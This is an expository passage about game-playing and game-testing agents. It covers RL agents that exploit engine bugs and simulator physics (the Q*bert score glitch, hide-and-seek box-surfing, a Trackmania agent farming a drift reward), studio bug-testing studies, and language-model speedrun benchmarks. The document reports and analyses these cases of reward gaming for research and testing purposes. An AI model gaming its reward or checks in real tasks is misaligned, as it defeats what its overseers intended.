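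The percentages are probably higher than such programs would achieve on a commercial game. The test oracle is a program that checks the game against a list of rules from the developer, such as that the player must never overlap a wall or win without the key. Each of the 45 bugs changed the rules of a tiny game whose intended behaviour Ariyurek and colleagues had written down. They did not test the engine that runs those rules, where errors like the object overflow would occur.

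Some of the bugs also let the player leave the grid. A speedrunner would have kept going, but the agents had no model of the space outside, and exploring it disrupted their training, so Ariyurek and colleagues penalized them for continuing.

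## Learning agents that found exploits while trying to win

Ariyurek and colleagues compared human testers with programs including Sarsa, a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm that they rewarded for testing things such as walls. Researchers more often reward an RL agent for winning, scoring or finishing quickly, and several of these agents have found errors that nobody had asked them to look for.

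### How a reward becomes behaviour

An RL agent repeatedly receives a description of the game, such as the last few images on the screen, and chooses an action. After each action, it receives a number called the reward, which the researchers have defined. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns descriptions into actions. Training changes the policy to increase the expected value of

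G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Researchers commonly do this in one of two ways. In Q-learning, the network estimates the G that would follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods let the agent play many games, then make an action more likely if a higher G than usual followed it. Neither calculation includes what the game's designers intended. If an engine error leads to a higher G than anything else the agent has tried, training makes the agent cause the error more often, just as it would teach the agent to jump over a pit.

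The formula also makes some errors hard to find. Suppose an agent acts 15 times a second, a common rate in research on Atari games, and γ is 0.99. A reward a minute later is 900 actions away, so it counts for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about one ten-thousandth, of the same reward now. The reward from a trick that takes a minute to set up would therefore hardly affect training.

### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, released for the Atari 2600 in 1983, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to change their colour while enemies give chase. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s that can do the same job as RL but ignores individual actions and uses only the final score.

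1. Make 798 copies of a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, and add random noise to each copy.
2. Let each copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the best 50.
4. Replace the network with a weighted average of those 50, in which better copies count for more, and start again.

The formula gives the best copy about 8 per cent of the weight, whether it wins by ten points or by a million. A copy that triggered a bug by luck could therefore change the network only a little. The exploit would probably last only if later copies kept triggering the bug.

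Chrabaszcz and colleagues made three training runs for each game, using 400 processors for ten hours each time. Over thirty test games, the networks from two of the Q*bert runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, and the third averaged about 263,000. The third network finishes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game doesn't move on to the second level. The platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the researchers' time limit of about 28 minutes of play ends the game.

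This happened in only eight of the thirty test games. Each game started after a random number of idle moves, up to thirty, and the same network got a low score in the other 22. The eight scores near a million account for nearly all of the average. The exploit was also missing from two of the three training runs, so a team that had stopped after two might never have seen it. It doesn't show up in the scores from early in training either. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested networks saved after two hours or a billion frames, whichever came first, and none averaged more than 8,000.

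Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know what caused the bug. They described the scores as unprecedented, but a player could still have seen the platforms blink before. The network was playing the original game program in an emulator, so the error is probably in the cartridge. But emulators can introduce errors, and the researchers report no test on a console.

Another Q*bert network used a trick that doesn't depend on a bug. It waits until an enemy is right next to it, then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points for an extra life to replace the lost one, and the network repeats this endlessly. By EZScape's distinction, this trick is an exploit, while the blinking platforms are a glitch.

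The same method failed to learn much simpler things in other games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most of the networks dived to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Alien, the best network learned to pick up an item that makes the player invincible and attack enemies where they appear, but it didn't react when the invincibility ended.

### Riding on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek. They built the game in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many robotics researchers use. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab an object or lock it in place. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 96. After that, each hider gets 1 if all the hiders are out of sight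 and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite.

The agents received no reward for using objects, but each side's success pushed the other to change. The table shows roughly how many games the agents had played when each new behaviour appeared. The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played | New behaviour |
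|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes first |

Baker and colleagues had expected the third change to be the last. But a seeker could still push a box next to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. In reality, a person standing on a box can't drag it along, because their pull on the box and the push of their feet against it cancel out. In the simulation, an agent moves by applying a force to its own body, even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it holds the box beneath it, the box moves too. The simulator handled the forces correctly, but the programmers had left a condition out of the rule that produced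 them, much as Valve's code for jumping never checked which way the player was moving.

OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Packt Hub reports that hiders in the project learned to remove the ramps from the arena by exploiting how the simulator handles contact between objects, and that seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented physically impossible events such as walking through walls, but these tricks show that its handling of contact was not fully reliable.

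In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever. The researchers stopped this with a penalty of −10 for going too far outside a square 18 metres wide. Ariyurek and colleagues similarly penalised agents that left the grid.

The game let seekers ride on boxes from the start, but they took about 380 million games to learn to do it. Riding on boxes probably gained them little while the ramps still worked, and it became worthwhile once the hiders locked the ramps. An agent that plays to win may therefore leave an error unexploited for a long time until some other change makes it useful.

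Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. A single agent moved the boxes a lot when the researchers measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, but much less when they also included rotation and speed. Antithesis had a similar problem with its fuzzer, because people had to decide which differences between game states mattered.

### Linesight and the shortcut on A02

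Trackmania Nations Forever is a better test of what agents add to human search, because thousands of people had already raced the same tracks. Hall of Dreams lists eight people or groups who had published Trackmania-playing programs by the start of 2024. The earliest program, from 2017, copied human driving and flipped off the track at the end of its test run. The most advanced was Linesight, an open-source project that uses reinforcement learning.

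Linesight's network receives a small greyscale image of the screen. Its reward is based on how far the car gets along a reference path in the next seven seconds. On ESL-Hockolicious, a track made in 2008, the agent trained for eighty hours with the game running at nine times normal speed. It finished in 54.06 seconds, a time no person had reached until the track was six years old. This would have tied for 20th place in the category that excludes shortcuts.

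Linesight's developers later reported beating ten of twelve world records on official campaign tracks. They classify all their runs as tool-assisted and forbid users from submitting them to the official leaderboards. The runs use the game's ordinary physics, so these times are possible in the game, though not necessarily for a person.

The claim about a new shortcut has much weaker support. Marshall writes in *AI*, a blog post about one of the project's videos, that the agent found a faster route on track A02 and beat a six-year-old record. Linesight's documentation mentions neither the track nor a new route. The record also can't have been six years old. Hall of Dreams still gave Hockolicious as the project's main result at the start of 2024, so the campaign records must be later, and according to Coconote, people had broken the A02 record several times from 2022 onwards.

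Players had also found more than one fast route by then. A spreadsheet by Link, DarkLink and colleagues lists the best human and tool-assisted times on every campaign track. The human record on A02 is 15.26 seconds. A tool-assisted run from 27 February 2024 takes 14.97 seconds on the same route, and one from the day before takes 14.78 seconds on a different route. An agent could therefore have beaten the human record on a route that players already knew. Marshall doesn't give the agent's time or describe its route, so there is no good evidence that it discovered a new one.

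### Yosh and the seam in the road

Yosh, who makes videos about Trackmania, has trained agents to play the game since 2020. One early agent exploited its reward instead of the game engine. Yosh wanted it to learn to drift, so he rewarded drifting, and it drifted constantly at low speed. According to PC Gamer's *One man's years-long quest to train an 'unbeatable' Trackmania AI*, he fixed this by rewarding drifts only above a certain speed.

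In 2025 he tried A01, the first track of the campaign, where the human record was 23.79 seconds. Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record* describes how the time fell in stages.

1. After 400 hours of training, the agent was regularly within hundredths of a second of the record. It eventually drove 23.75 without help.
2. The agent could act only 20 times a second, too slowly to hold the best drift angle. Yosh added a helper program that set the angle automatically, and the time fell to 23.72.
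3. He then trained the agent on separate sections of the track and used a brute-force search, as authors of tool-assisted runs do, to try things it hadn't learned. This revealed a slightly misaligned seam in the road. It can bounce the car so that the downhill jump starts earlier, and the car keeps far more speed. The final time was 23.64.

The seam is an error in the track, like the tiny gaps in the floors of Super Mario 64, so this run did depend on unintended physics. Dexerto credits the discovery to the AI, but by its own account the brute-force search found the seam, not the agent. Dexerto also says that even tool-assisted runs had struggled to match 23.64 seconds. That is true only of the route used for the human record, where the best tool-assisted time in Link and colleagues' spreadsheet is 23.66. A July 2023 run on a different route takes only 17.61 seconds.

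The seam is part of the official track, so every driver passes near it. In August 2025 a player called Rollin lowered the human record by a hundredth of a second, to 23.78 seconds.

### How much practice it took

The table compares the agents' training with the time people had spent on the same game or track.

| Agent | Practice | Earlier search by people |
|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Up to thousands of updates, each from 798 games | 35 years, by an unknown number of players |
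| Hide-and-seek | 380 million games before riding on boxes | Only the researchers' own work on the game |
| Linesight on Hockolicious | About 720 hours of driving | About 15 years and millions of attempts |
| Yosh's agent on A01 | About 400 hours of training | 17 years |

The hide-and-seek agents needed by far the most games, 380 million. A person playing one game a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to play that many. The computers took 34 hours to play the 132 million games that one set of agents needed to learn to lock the ramps. At that rate, 380 million games would take about four days.

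Linesight's agent needed 720 hours of practice, much less than the players of Hockolicious as a group. The track takes about a minute, so even one million complete attempts would add up to over 16,000 hours. Wirtual, a professional player and commentator, had spent ten thousand hours or more on the game, but Wirtual can drive well on any track, whereas Linesight's agent had practised for that one. PedroAI, a project that tried to train a single agent for every track, ran for 169 days. Its agent could finish all 100 of the tracks that Hall of Dreams describes, but on almost all of them its average time was slower than the bronze medal time, the game's lowest award.

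### Faster driving on a known route

Much of the difference in practice probably comes from the information the agents started with. Linesight's agent had a path to follow, but the hide-and-seek agents had to work out for themselves what boxes and ramps were good for. Having a path saves a lot of searching but makes shortcuts harder to find. Over the 65 campaign tracks, the human records in the spreadsheet total 6,465 seconds and the best tool-assisted runs total 3,188, about half as much. Most of that difference must come from shortcuts, because on tracks where the spreadsheet also gives a tool-assisted run along the record route, that run usually saves less than half a second. An agent that follows a reference path can find these small savings but may never try the shortcuts that save much more time.

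Yosh's agents have missed shortcuts too. He called one unbeatable because he couldn't beat it on any of the three tracks he had built for it. Other players soon found shortcuts on all three, which had no checkpoints between start and finish. Wirtual raced the agent on the simplest track without using shortcuts, and needed more than ten hours to beat its time of 29.00 seconds, which he did by 0.02 seconds. A day later, Linesight announced a time half a second faster than both.

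Agents also struggle to learn tricks that help only when done well. Trackmania players take tight corners with the neo-slide, a drift that keeps the car's speed up. The player steers fully, lets go for a split second, then steers again while braking. Yosh's agent had almost certainly done this by accident during hundreds of hours of driving. But a badly done neo-slide is slower than not doing one, so the agent learned to avoid them. Mario's backwards long jump would pose the same difficulty, because at first it adds speed only when something cuts the jump short. An agent rewarded for speed would probably learn not to try it.

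Yosh worked around this problem by rewarding every neo-slide at first, whether it helped or not. Once the agent could do them well, he removed the extra reward, and the agent gradually stopped using them except where they saved time. The method requires someone who already knows the trick and can write a reward for it.

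## Learning agents as bug testers in game studios

Game studios want to find unknown errors, so they can't write a reward for each one, as Yosh did for the neo-slide. They still have good reason to automate the search. In *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) estimated that testing the 601 features of Electronic Arts' (EA) shooting game Battlefield V by hand would take about half a million hours, or 300 years of work for one person.

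EA already used scripted bots called AutoPlayers for part of this work. A tester gives a bot an order, such as defending a place, and the bot carries it out with hand-written rules. It normally follows a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces that characters are meant to walk on. A bot that keeps to this map will miss many places where players get stuck or leave the level. An RL agent can use the same controls as a player and go wherever the engine allows.

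### Variety and a way to recognise bugs

An agent trained only to win makes a poor tester because it learns to repeat whatever works best and stops going near bugs that lie off its usual route. Researchers therefore add a reward for variety, usually for reaching parts of the game the agent has seldom visited. Rewarding variety alone isn't enough, because many bugs appear only after the player has completed something difficult.

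A testing agent also needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether what happened was a bug. The Q*bert network didn't need one because its points counted either way, but a studio has to distinguish errors, which it will fix, from clever but legitimate strategies, which it will leave alone.

### Two studies on test maps

EA's first study, *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), compared RL agents with scripted bots that follow a navigation mesh in small, purpose-built maps. The researchers had removed the collision from one wall, and the RL agents learned to exploit this. The agents also found all five places where the researchers had set up a character to get stuck. The method can therefore work, but the researchers knew in advance which bugs were there.

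Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a harder map, 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with series of jumps, climbable walls and lifts. They trained 320 agents at once and rewarded them only for novelty. Their program keeps a list of places that the agents have visited. If an agent is more than 5 metres from every place on the list, its position becomes a new entry. Otherwise, the program adds one to the visit count N of the nearest entry. The agent's reward is

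R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500).

An agent earns a reward of almost 0.5 for reaching a new place and nothing for a place that agents have visited 500 times. Each attempt lasts a minute of play, and the next one starts from a place on the list, preferably one with few visits, much as search programs return to saved states.

The agents covered 90 per cent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that moved randomly from the same kind of starting places reached only the easy parts. This may be because the entries were 5 metres apart, so a random agent had to make many correct moves in a row to get a new starting place.

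To catch agents leaving the level, the researchers drew a boundary around the play area, and the program saved the path of any agent that crossed it. One path went through a wall that they had made passable as a test. Agents also ran into bugs that nobody had planned. In an early version of the map, some got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. A badly sloped corner also let agents climb to a platform that they should have reached only by lift. To find places where players get stuck, the researchers looked for spots where unusually many attempts ended. They found every trap they had planted and an unplanned gap between two platforms.

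The unplanned errors are better evidence than the planted ones, but they were in a new map built for an experiment, where mistakes are easier to find than in a game that testers have already worked through.

The reward also leaves out much of what speedrunners look for. It depends only on position, so an agent that broke the speed cap would earn nothing extra unless the speed took it somewhere new. An agent a metre inside a wall would count as standing beside it. Each attempt ends when the agent crosses the boundary, so agents never explore what lies beyond.

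Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that several curiosity-driven agents working together covered more of a 3D game than one agent did, and in less time.

### Helicopters and zero gravity

Gillberg and colleagues describe how EA tried RL agents in games that were still in production. In Battlefield 2042, the team wanted to check that helicopters could reach every intended place without getting stuck, but scripted bots struggled to fly them. At that stage even expert players found the helicopters very hard to steer, and the developers kept changing how they flew. Dead Space (2023) posed a similar problem in its zero-gravity sections, where the player can move in any direction. The team trained agents only to steer, by rewarding them for following a series of points through the air, and kept the scripted bots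 for everything else.

Training takes a lot of play, and a full-size game runs slowly, so the team worked first in a simple imitation of the game and then in a stripped-down level of the real one. They could run 250 agents on five servers in Battlefield 2042, a multiplayer game, but only seven agents in Dead Space, a single-player game.

They also tried running Battlefield 2042 faster than normal, as Linesight's developers did with Trackmania. The game's collision detection became unreliable, and parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of training. Players would never see this error at normal speed, so a studio that speeds up its game for testing may collect false bug reports.

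Any change to a game can make a trained agent useless. The team advises working on a stable copy of the game, planning to retrain, and using RL only where scripts fail. They conclude that adding RL to a scripted system is possible but difficult. They don't report how many bugs the agents found, so the paper is evidence that a studio can run such agents but provides little evidence of how well the agents test.

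### Beating the goalie in NHL 26

In EA's ice hockey game NHL 26, human testers look for ways of scoring that beat the computer-controlled goalie too easily, and they have to look again whenever the goalie's behaviour changes. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to do this search on a development version of the game. Each agent controlled one attacker against the goalie and earned a reward for every goal, with smaller rewards for good shots and for moving the puck closer. It could act only once every five frames, and the program smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could copy whatever it learned.

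The researchers first trained twenty agents separately in the ordinary way. Nine learned the same shot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven learned the same backhand from the right. A studio using this method would probably have to fix both exploits before finding a third, so the researchers then trained agents one after another.

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90 per cent of its attempts or stops improving.
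2. Let it score 100 goals, then record the average position of its shots and the most common type.
3. Train a new agent, which gets no reward for a shot of the same type within 2 metres of a recorded position.
4. Repeat, adding each new way of scoring to the record.

The reward closes off old methods, so these agents, unlike those in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, need no opponent that adapts.

Ten agents took 14 hours to train on one PC, and they found the two usual shots and eight others. In a longer series, 30 agents took 48 hours to train, and 19 learned to score on at least 10 per cent of attempts. Only 3 of the last 11 did, so the researchers stopped there.

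Fuchs and colleagues showed their first results to the game's developers, and six of the agents' ways of scoring matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The agents had played an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. The researchers report no new exploits. They also don't say how many the testers had found in total, so outsiders can't calculate what share the agents missed. They keep secret which shots are exploits, to stop players from using them.

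With this method, people still have to judge whether a shot is an exploit or a good shot that the designers intended, and whether a fix has worked. Two series that started from different random numbers found partly different shots, so an exploit that is missing from a later series may still be in the game. Running the old agent again doesn't settle the question either, because a slight change in the goalie can make the agent fail even if a person could still use the exploit.

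One agent surprised the researchers by scoring without shooting. Their program missed these goals at first because it recorded a strategy only when the agent shot. The researchers had defined what counted as a different way of scoring before they knew all the ways to score.

### Seventy-six old bugs at NetEase

Better evidence on how many bugs such agents find comes from the Chinese game company NetEase. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to design four test oracles. Their system trains a population of agents with RL and an evolutionary method, and balances winning against exploring. It found three previously unknown bugs in two popular commercial games, and the developers confirmed all three. Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, report that one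 of the games in the *Wuji* study had thirty human testers.

The system found three new bugs in games that people were already testing, but that doesn't show how many it missed. *GBGallery* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) could measure this because it used bugs that NetEase had already fixed. The researchers put 76 of them back into five of NetEase's games, then ran five testing methods on each game for 12 hours, five times over. The simplest method chose random actions. The others were DQN (a form of Q-learning), A2C (a policy gradient method), A2C with an added curiosity reward, and Wuji.

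The table shows averages for a single run.

| Method | Program statements run | Game states reached | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 55% | 43% | 15.0% |
| DQN | 53% | 45% | 18.7% |
| A2C | 57% | 42% | 16.6% |
| A2C with curiosity | 56% | 52% | 22.6% |
| Wuji | 55% | 50% | 23.2% |

(The paper gives 60 per cent of statements for random actions, but its own figures for the five games average 55.)

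Even Wuji found fewer than a quarter of the 76 bugs in an average run, about eight percentage points more than random play. Adding curiosity to A2C raised its average from about 13 bugs to 17, the most direct evidence here that a reward for variety helps. Different methods found different bugs, and together they found 40 across all their runs.

The share of the program that a method ran was a poor guide to the number of bugs it found. Within half an hour, all five methods had run most of the code they would ever run, because every match uses the same basic functions. In four of the five games, the number of bugs found was more closely related to the number of game states reached than to this share.

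In *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (2025), agents guided by a language model ran over 94 per cent of the branches in newly modified code, nearly double the figure for ordinary reinforcement learning. This would help a studio check that a change works. But agents that aim for code coverage can still miss bugs, because a line of code may fail only in one rare state of the game, and an agent can run the line without reaching that state.

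Random play found some bugs that all the trained agents missed. In a NetEase game about building towers to stop monsters, the screen still shows an attack value of 10 after the player destroys every tower, when it should show zero. The trained agents earned rewards for adding towers and lost rewards for destroying them, so they avoided the one situation that reveals the bug. Random play was too poor to find other bugs in the same game, which involved skills that players can use only in the last 45 seconds.

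Many of the 36 bugs that every method missed appear only in situations that sensible play avoids. In a tank game, for example, a healing skill that should work only on the player's own side also heals any enemy within a small range. Opposing tanks that get this close usually destroy each other first, so the bug rarely shows.

### New bugs and known ones

People at NetEase had already found all 76 bugs, so the experiment can't show how well agents find bugs that people overlook. Li and colleagues also narrowed the selection by leaving out bugs in the payment system and many that they couldn't reproduce in the versions they had.

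Of the studies described here, only the one by Zheng and colleagues reports previously unknown bugs in a commercial game. EA's researchers found planted faults, mistakes in their own test map and exploits that testers already knew about. None of the EA or NetEase studies reports a trial in which agents and human testers searched the same version of a game for the same length of time. Ariyurek and colleagues compared people with programs on the same bugs, but in tiny puzzle games.

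Most of this evidence comes from the studios. EA employees wrote all four EA papers, and outsiders can't check the papers against the development versions of the games. NetEase developers worked on the study of the 76 bugs, but Li and colleagues published the games and bugs so others can repeat the tests. Three of those games are available only as compiled programs.

Studios also have little reason to publish lists of errors in games they are selling, so agents may have found new bugs that nobody outside has heard of. We can't tell from the papers whether they have.

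### Oracles for crashes, rules and frame rates

Li and colleagues could count the bugs that each method found because they had built oracles for them. They used five kinds.

- For crashes, check whether the game's process has ended.
- For freezes, check whether an action finishes within a time limit, or whether the game has reached a state known to cause the freeze.
- For errors in the rules, insert a condition that must always hold. In the tower game, for example, there should never be more than 12 towers on the map.
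- For problems of balance, set limits, such as the most health that a monster should have.
- For display errors, compare what the player's screen shows with the values on the server.

Only the crash check works without any knowledge of the game, and only 10 of the 76 bugs were crashes. More than half, 39, were errors in the rules, and to recognise those, somebody has to write down how the game should behave. Ricksand met the same difficulty when trying to define a glitch from the code alone.

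EA's boundary is a simple oracle of this kind, because a designer states where players may go and the program reports anyone who leaves. Checking frame rate takes even less knowledge of the game, since any sharp drop is unwelcome. Tufano and colleagues rewarded an agent both for playing well and for finding places where the game slows down. They first tried this on CartPole, a simple game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, and marked two stretches of the track as slow. Their agent entered at least one of them in a median of 984 games out of 1,000, compared with 706 for an agent trained only to play. The slowdowns were simulated, and the agent got a large reward for entering the marked stretches, so the test is better evidence that the reward works than that the agent can detect a real problem. They then used the method on SuperTuxKart, an open-source 3D racing game, where it found areas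 with unusually low frame rates.

None of these general checks would catch the overflow that starts the code execution trick in Super Mario Bros., because at first it has no visible effect.

### Models that judge footage

Many errors are obvious to a person watching the screen. Researchers have tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can spot them too. *RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier test set, GlitchBench, contains screenshots from many games, with and without glitches, and that PhysGame contains 880 videos of events that break ordinary physics. *VideoGameQA-Bench* covers more of a tester's job, including visual regression testing (checking whether a change to a game has spoiled how it looks) and writing bug reports.

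A single screenshot often doesn't contain enough information to identify a glitch. In one example, GPT-5 saw only a screenshot of a robot that had lost an arm and judged that nothing was missing. It noticed the error when it also saw an earlier frame of the robot with both arms. The earlier frame shows the model how the game should look, much as a written rule tells a program how the game should behave.

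Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 frames from an open-source shooting game. Half the frames had planted glitches, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each model was right when given the test frame alone, the test frame plus a clean frame chosen by a person, or the test frame plus the most recent frame the model had classified as clean.

| Model | Test frame alone | With a person's choice | With the model's choice |
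|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 77% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67% | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 73% | 70% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 57% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% | 63% | 61% |

When shown only the test frame, GPT-5 caught 34 per cent of the glitches and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the clean frames. When it was also given a clean frame for comparison, it caught 64 per cent of the glitches and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the clean frames. The comparison frame made Gemini worse overall. It caught 98 per cent of the glitches but also flagged about 70 per cent of the clean frames, apparently because it treated almost any difference as an error. Models released since then may well do better.

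Scores on public test sets can also be misleading. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 100 images from a real development project, half of them with known bugs. GPT-4o was right on 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, although it had scored 82.9 per cent on images from *VideoGameQA-Bench*. The paper attributes the gap to the subtle faults that testers deal with in practice. Its own system did much better at the narrower task of finding the frame that shows a bug in a clip of about nine seconds, and its first choice was right 89 per cent of the time.

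Real footage also contains far fewer glitches than these tests. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection* (2026) covers 19,738 frames from 41 hours of play, an average of one frame every seven and a half seconds. If one frame in a thousand showed a glitch, there would be about 20 such frames. At the rates it reached on single frames, GPT-5 would catch about seven of them and raise about 900 false alarms. A clip through a wall can last a fraction of a second, so it could easily fall between two sampled frames.

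A language model can also look for bugs by playing the game itself, rather than judging someone else's footage. In *GBQA*, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48.39 per cent of the planted bugs. AI agents had built the games and inserted the bugs, and human experts checked the results, so no studio's testers had removed the easy ones beforehand.

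## Language-model agents as speedrunners and code readers

Language-model agents are language models that can run tools and act on the results. They can search a game without seeing the screen, either by editing a list of button presses and replaying it or by reading the game's program.

### Editing a list of inputs

A tool-assisted speedrun is a list of inputs for each frame, so a language model can edit it like any other text. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Patronus AI, tests how well agents do this.

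1. The agent submits a complete list of inputs, from switching the game on to reaching the goal.
2. A program replays the list and reports the frame on which the player reached the goal, or that the run failed.
3. The agent changes the list and submits it again.
4. After 200 turns, the fastest list counts as the agent's result.

This is the same search over inputs that makers of tool-assisted speedruns do, but without save states or a view of the game's memory. Each turn, the agent gets back only a single number or a failure. Early edits are also risky. If the agent cuts three frames from a jump near the start, every later press happens three frames sooner, when enemies may be in different places, so the rest of the list may fail even though nothing in it has changed.

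Fujinuma and colleagues used two versions of this test. In the seeded version, the agent starts from a list that already reaches the goal, and in the other it builds one from scratch. They also ran a more common test, the online setting, in which the agent looks at the screen and chooses its next few actions while the game runs.

The benchmark has ten games. Six are commercial titles, including Super Mario Bros., Pokémon Blue and Civilization, and one is a maze puzzle that runs in a browser. The other three, SuperTux, Tuxemon and TuxCart, are open-source counterparts of Mario, Pokémon and Mario Kart that are less likely to be covered in models' training data. The paper gives results for only five of the ten.

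### Pokémon Blue

Agents in the online setting had to reach the first badge, the prize for beating the first of the game's gym leaders.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the human time |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |

Kimi K3 got stuck long before the badge. The human time seems to come from the opening of a record glitchless run of the whole game. That player couldn't use glitches and was trying to finish the game quickly rather than reach the badge as fast as possible, so the fastest possible time to the badge is probably lower than 40,435 frames.

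Opus 5 lost two battles on the way, and the game sent it back each time. Fujinuma and colleagues then used its run as the starting point for editing. Kimi K3 improved it most, by 24.4 per cent, to about 121,000 frames, still three times the human figure. Its biggest gain came around turn 90, when it avoided one of the two defeats. This was a useful correction of an ordinary mistake, but far from the discovery of a new technique.

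On Tuxemon, the best agent improved its seed by only 5.9 per cent, and four of the eleven never reached the gym. Fujinuma and colleagues suggest that the models did better on Pokémon because it appeared in their training data. Differences between the seeds may also explain the gap, since the Pokémon seed contained two time-consuming defeats, whereas the Tuxemon seed was a scripted route that may have had less to cut. The change in ranking is somewhat better evidence for their explanation. Kimi K3 led on Pokémon and made no progress on Tuxemon, while Inkling-Small came last on Pokémon and third on Tuxemon. However, the paper reports no repeated runs, so the change could be due to chance.

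### Starting from scratch

All eleven agents tried the first level of SuperTux in both offline versions. The seed was a slow run of 9,498 frames that GPT-5.6 Sol had made in the online setting. The table shows three of the results, measured in frames.

| Agent | With the seed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9,428 | 1,844 |
| GLM 5.3 | 8,412 | 1,845 |
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,405 |

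Eight agents finished the level from scratch, and each was faster than it had been with the seed, by up to about 5.1 times. The slowest took 2,405 frames, compared with 8,412 for the best seeded result. The other three agents never finished without the seed.

Fujinuma and colleagues explain that an agent with a working run makes small changes to it and so keeps its route. Linesight's agent in Trackmania had the same weakness. Part of the effect must also come from how slow this seed was, since it took five times as long as necessary. A seed from an expert would presumably have helped the agents, but the SuperTux test didn't include one.

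### More attempts per turn

An agent that replays one list per turn gets 200 attempts in 200 turns, far fewer than a human author's tens of thousands of re-records. Fujinuma and colleagues also let some agents replay up to 200 lists per turn, which allows up to 40,000 attempts.

GLM 5.2 then came close to the human record of 37.6 seconds on the first level of Super Mario Land. The only reported run from scratch with the usual number of attempts had settled at 3,599 frames, or about a minute. On SuperTux, three agents with the larger allowance also improved greatly on their seed, a human player's run, partly by avoiding most of the deaths in it.

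Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that the number of attempts matters more than the choice of model. The evidence is weak, because they report results with the larger allowance of attempts for only three agents on SuperTux and one on Super Mario Land, and the SuperTux agents started from a different seed than in the main test. But the conclusion fits the results of eien86's Pac-Man search and those of Trackmania players once they had TMInterface.

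### Three frames off a run from 2003

Fujinuma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a complete tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. that they call near-optimal. The run takes 18,834 frames, and the agent cut three frames from it in 200 turns.

The run is by the player Bisqwit and dates from December 2003. The paper's reference list gives its time as 5 minutes 15.65 seconds and marks it as obsolete. Today's best tool-assisted runs take about 4 minutes 54 seconds. Even allowing for differences in when players start and stop the clock, they are well over a thousand frames faster than the 2003 run, which the agent improved by three frames.

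The paper doesn't say where the agent saved them. Because of the 21-frame rule, they probably came from the last level. If so, the agent gained nothing from the wall clips and flagpole glitches that account for most of the later progress.

In another test, an agent merged two faster runs from TASVideos and beat the better of them by 26 frames. Merging runs makes sense in a game whose levels are nearly independent.

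Fujinuma and colleagues report no glitches that were new to players. They mention the 2026 discovery in Super Mario Bros. as an example of what speedrunning demands, but people made that discovery. An agent in this benchmark would have had little chance of making it, since its only feedback is the finishing frame, which the first overflow doesn't change.

### Turning old games back into source code

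An agent that reads a game's code can notice an error without causing it. But studios rarely publish their source code, so someone first has to decompile the game, as volunteers did with Super Mario 64. Language-model agents have made decompiling much faster.

Lewis's *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* describes decompiling one function at a time. He tries to write code that compiles to the same bytes as the original, and brings in agents when he gets stuck. He also wants the code to look like what a programmer of the period would have written, because later functions reuse the same data structures.

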